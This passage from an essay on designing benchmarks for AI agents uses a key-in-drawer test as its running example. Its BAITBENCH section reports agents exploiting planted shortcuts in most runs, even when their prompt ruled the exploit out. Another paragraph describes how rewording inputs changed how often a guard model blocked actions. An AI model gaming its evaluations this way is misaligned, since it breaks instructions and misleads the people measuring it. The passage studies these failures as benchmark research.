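Real agents rarely match one column exactly. Suppose an agent averages 1.8 steps in new rooms with the same rule. It might go to the printer in half of the episodes and follow the frequencies in the other half, or it might go to the printer 82% of the time and otherwise search at random. In the matched control, the first strategy would average about 4 steps and the second 5.5. In the reversed condition, they would average 7.2 and 5.9.

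An agent can also combine two patterns within an episode, by trying the drawer beside the printer first and then trying drawers 1 to 10 in order. This agent needs 1 step in new rooms, so it looks like a pure rule-learner. It averages 3.2 steps in the matched control and 8.5 in the reversed condition. Recording which drawer the agent opens first would also help identify it, because it always starts beside the printer.

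Some of the differences between conditions may come from the editing itself. Demirkiran and Ernstberger controlled for this with a placebo edit that changed only the formatting. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 as a guard on 64 actions, three times per version. Rewording a label in the input lowered the share of actions it blocked by 8.3 percentage points, and replacing tool names with meaningless ones raised it by 11.5. The placebo lowered it by only 1.6, which could be chance. All the changes in blocking were on actions labelled as safe. GPT-5.6 Luna showed almost no effect, so the Haiku result may not hold for other models. The reworded label may also have differed slightly in meaning, which nobody checked with human readers. In the drawer test, repainting the walls would be a suitable placebo.

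### Plant a shortcut and take it away

Designers can also build in a shortcut, so that they know what to look for. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) does this with three small data-modelling tasks. An agent repeatedly improves a program that predicts values in a table, and it can check its score on a public test set without limit. The researchers then score the final program on a held-out set without the shortcut.

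In one task, the rows come from recurring sources, such as users or devices. The data's features predict about 40% of the variation in the values, a fixed offset for each source accounts for another 40%, and the remaining 20% is noise. A program can look up the offsets for the public test set, which has the same sources as the training data, but not for the held-out set, which has new sources.

Seven agents, built on models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, made about 180 runs each. Two language models judged whether each final program exploited a shortcut, and 57.1% of their verdicts were yes. The rate was 82.5% for the task with recurring sources, 72.5% for one with near-duplicate rows, and 16.3% for a control task with coin flips as labels, where there was nothing to learn. In the first two tasks, the median rise in prediction error from the public to the held-out set was 1.005 for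 runs judged to have exploited a shortcut and 0.012 for the others. The judges had seen these errors, though, so the difference doesn't independently confirm their verdicts.

Whether looking up a source is cheating depends on what the program is for. A company that wants predictions about its existing users would want their offsets included, and in half of the runs the instructions didn't rule this out. The other half are better evidence, because their prompt listed overlapping sources as an invalid way to improve the score. The rate in those runs was still 54.0%, compared with 60.2% in the others. The method measures reliance on a shortcut precisely, but it requires artificial data and only works for shortcuts that the designers thought of.

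### Treat failed episodes separately

If the drawer test had a limit of five steps, the agent with no pattern would fail half the time, and its successes would average 3 steps instead of 5.5. With a limit of ten, every search can finish. Where a limit that high is impractical, designers should report the success rate, the limit, the number of episodes that reached it, and the mean number of steps over all episodes. Two agents' step counts for successes are comparable only on instances that both solved.

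*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) reports the average number of steps models took to find keys on a grid, counting only successful episodes. On the smallest grid, GPT-5 mini averaged 23 steps and succeeded in 34% of episodes, while Gemini 3 Pro averaged 43 steps and succeeded in 50%. GPT-5 mini may play more efficiently, as the paper suggests, or it may have solved only the shorter games.

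Designers should also record why each episode ended. According to *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), researchers can treat an episode as censored if it reached a step limit fixed in advance, but not if it ended because the software couldn't read the agent's reply, since the agent's behaviour caused that ending. Outside services can also end episodes. In *DuplexWorld*, the provider of one voice model cut off route-finding sessions at its own limit, so that model's failures partly reflect the provider's rules.

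### Choose the number of episodes

A standard formula gives the number of episodes each agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level:

n ≈ 7.84 × (s₁² + s₂²) / d²

Here d is the difference between the two averages, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the step counts. In new rooms, the frequency-user and the agent with no pattern differ by 2.9 steps on average, with variances of about 6.0 and 8.3, so roughly 14 episodes per agent are enough. In the reversed condition, the rule-learner and the agent with no pattern differ by only half a step, so the test would need about 470 episodes per agent. We could tell these two agents apart after a few episodes by looking at which drawer they open first, since the rule-learner always starts beside the printer and the other agent does so one time in ten.

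New instances usually add more information than reruns of old ones. *Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark of scientific discovery in 80 simulated worlds, ran two agents three times on each world. Repeat attempts succeeded 70% of the time when the agent's first attempt at that world had succeeded, and 6% of the time when it had failed. The correlation between attempts at the same world was 0.66 for one agent and 0.69 for the other. With a correlation of about that size, running 100 worlds three times each gives an average only as precise as running 128 worlds once each.

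Reruns are still necessary for comparing agents on a fixed set of tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran agents ten times on the same 500 programming problems and found that an agent's highest and lowest success rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points from run to run, the formula gives nine full runs of each agent to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the weaker of two coding agents came out ahead in 28–44% of the possible three-run comparisons.

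### How much realism to keep

Random layouts remove shortcuts, but they also stop agents from using knowledge that helps in real homes and offices. A benchmark with only random layouts would rank the frequency-user equal to an agent that uses no pattern, since neither is faster there. But if a survey found that 80% of offices keep keys in the usual drawers and 20% have no pattern, the frequency-user would average 3.2 steps across those offices, and the other agent 5.5.

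Prior knowledge can greatly reduce the amount of practice an agent needs. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, Six, Panse and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a program describing how a game works, starting from ten recorded attempts, and then used the program to plan. The system was competitive with conventional learning systems that had played 330 times as many episodes. It did worse when they withheld information about what things in the game meant. A benchmark that removes all such information would therefore underestimate how quickly an agent can learn in a familiar setting.

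The results of TALES, a collection of text adventures, seem to show that models do worse when tasks become less regular. Cui and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 scored 100% on three sets of synthetic games, including ALFWorld, and 93.3% on a fourth. On 54 games that people wrote for entertainment, it scored 22.8% within 100 steps. GPT-6 Astra did best on these, with 24.9%. These scores are low partly because of the step limit, since even the walkthroughs reach only 58.2% of the points within 100 steps. With 500 steps, GPT-6 Astra reached 66.9% and the walkthroughs 95.8%.

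But the human-written games are longer as well as less regular, with walkthroughs that average 87 steps, compared with 6 for the ALFWorld games. Length probably isn't the whole explanation, because the best models in an earlier analysis didn't consistently finish even the seven human-written games that can be completed within 50 steps. Familiarity makes the human-written games easier, since many are well documented online and GPT-6 Astra partly follows walkthroughs it remembers. To isolate the effect of irregularity, designers would need newly written games of the same length, some regular and some not.

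In Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's grid game, the agent sometimes misreads a tile or fails to move, and conditions change every 25 steps. This is more realistic than a random layout, but when everything changes at once, it is hard to trace a failure to one cause. The researchers therefore also varied one factor at a time, but they ran only five games per setting, which is enough to detect only large effects.

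For a household or office agent, the best compromise is to report two scores, one for layouts sampled from real buildings and one for random layouts. The first score predicts how well the agent will do in use, and the difference between the two estimates how much it gains from knowing where things usually are. The main drawback is that real buildings have to be surveyed.

### Checklists, and changes that become training targets

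Zhu and colleagues turned their review into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Its three parts cover whether a task can be solved only with the intended skill, whether the scoring reflects success, and what the designers report. Its items include keeping the answers out of the agent's reach, clearing old data between tasks, providing a program that can solve every task, and investigating odd results in pilot runs. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, seven had flaws in the tasks, seven had flaws in the scoring, and all ten had gaps in reporting. Only MLE-bench reported statistical significance.

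Later designers have used the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve on published scientific models, closed several shortcuts found in pilot runs. But no item on the checklist covers changing a pattern to see whether the agent notices, so a benchmark could satisfy every item and still be solvable with a fixed search order.

The checklist also recommends freezing the test environment at release and updating the tasks over time. Designers can do both by publishing numbered versions. Updates matter because developers can train on any change they know about. If the reversed condition became public, an agent could learn that when the drawer beside the printer is empty, the key is in the mirror-image drawer. It would then take 2 steps in reversed rooms instead of 6, and would appear to have become good at recovering from a broken pattern.

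Demirkiran and Ernstberger recommend hidden test groups and regularly refreshed versions for this reason, although they didn't test whether guards adapt to published ones. The drawer test could keep one kind of change secret, such as moving the key three drawers along from the printer. Outsiders then can't check that condition, and the designers have to replace it once it leaks. An agent that has practised with many kinds of change may learn to check whether a pattern still holds, so training on altered rooms isn't necessarily bad. The secret condition tests whether the agent has learned this. If it soon needs only one step in a series of such rooms, it has learned to look for the new rule. If it still takes about 6.5 steps, trying the printer's drawer, then its mirror image, then the rest at random, it has learned only the published reversal.
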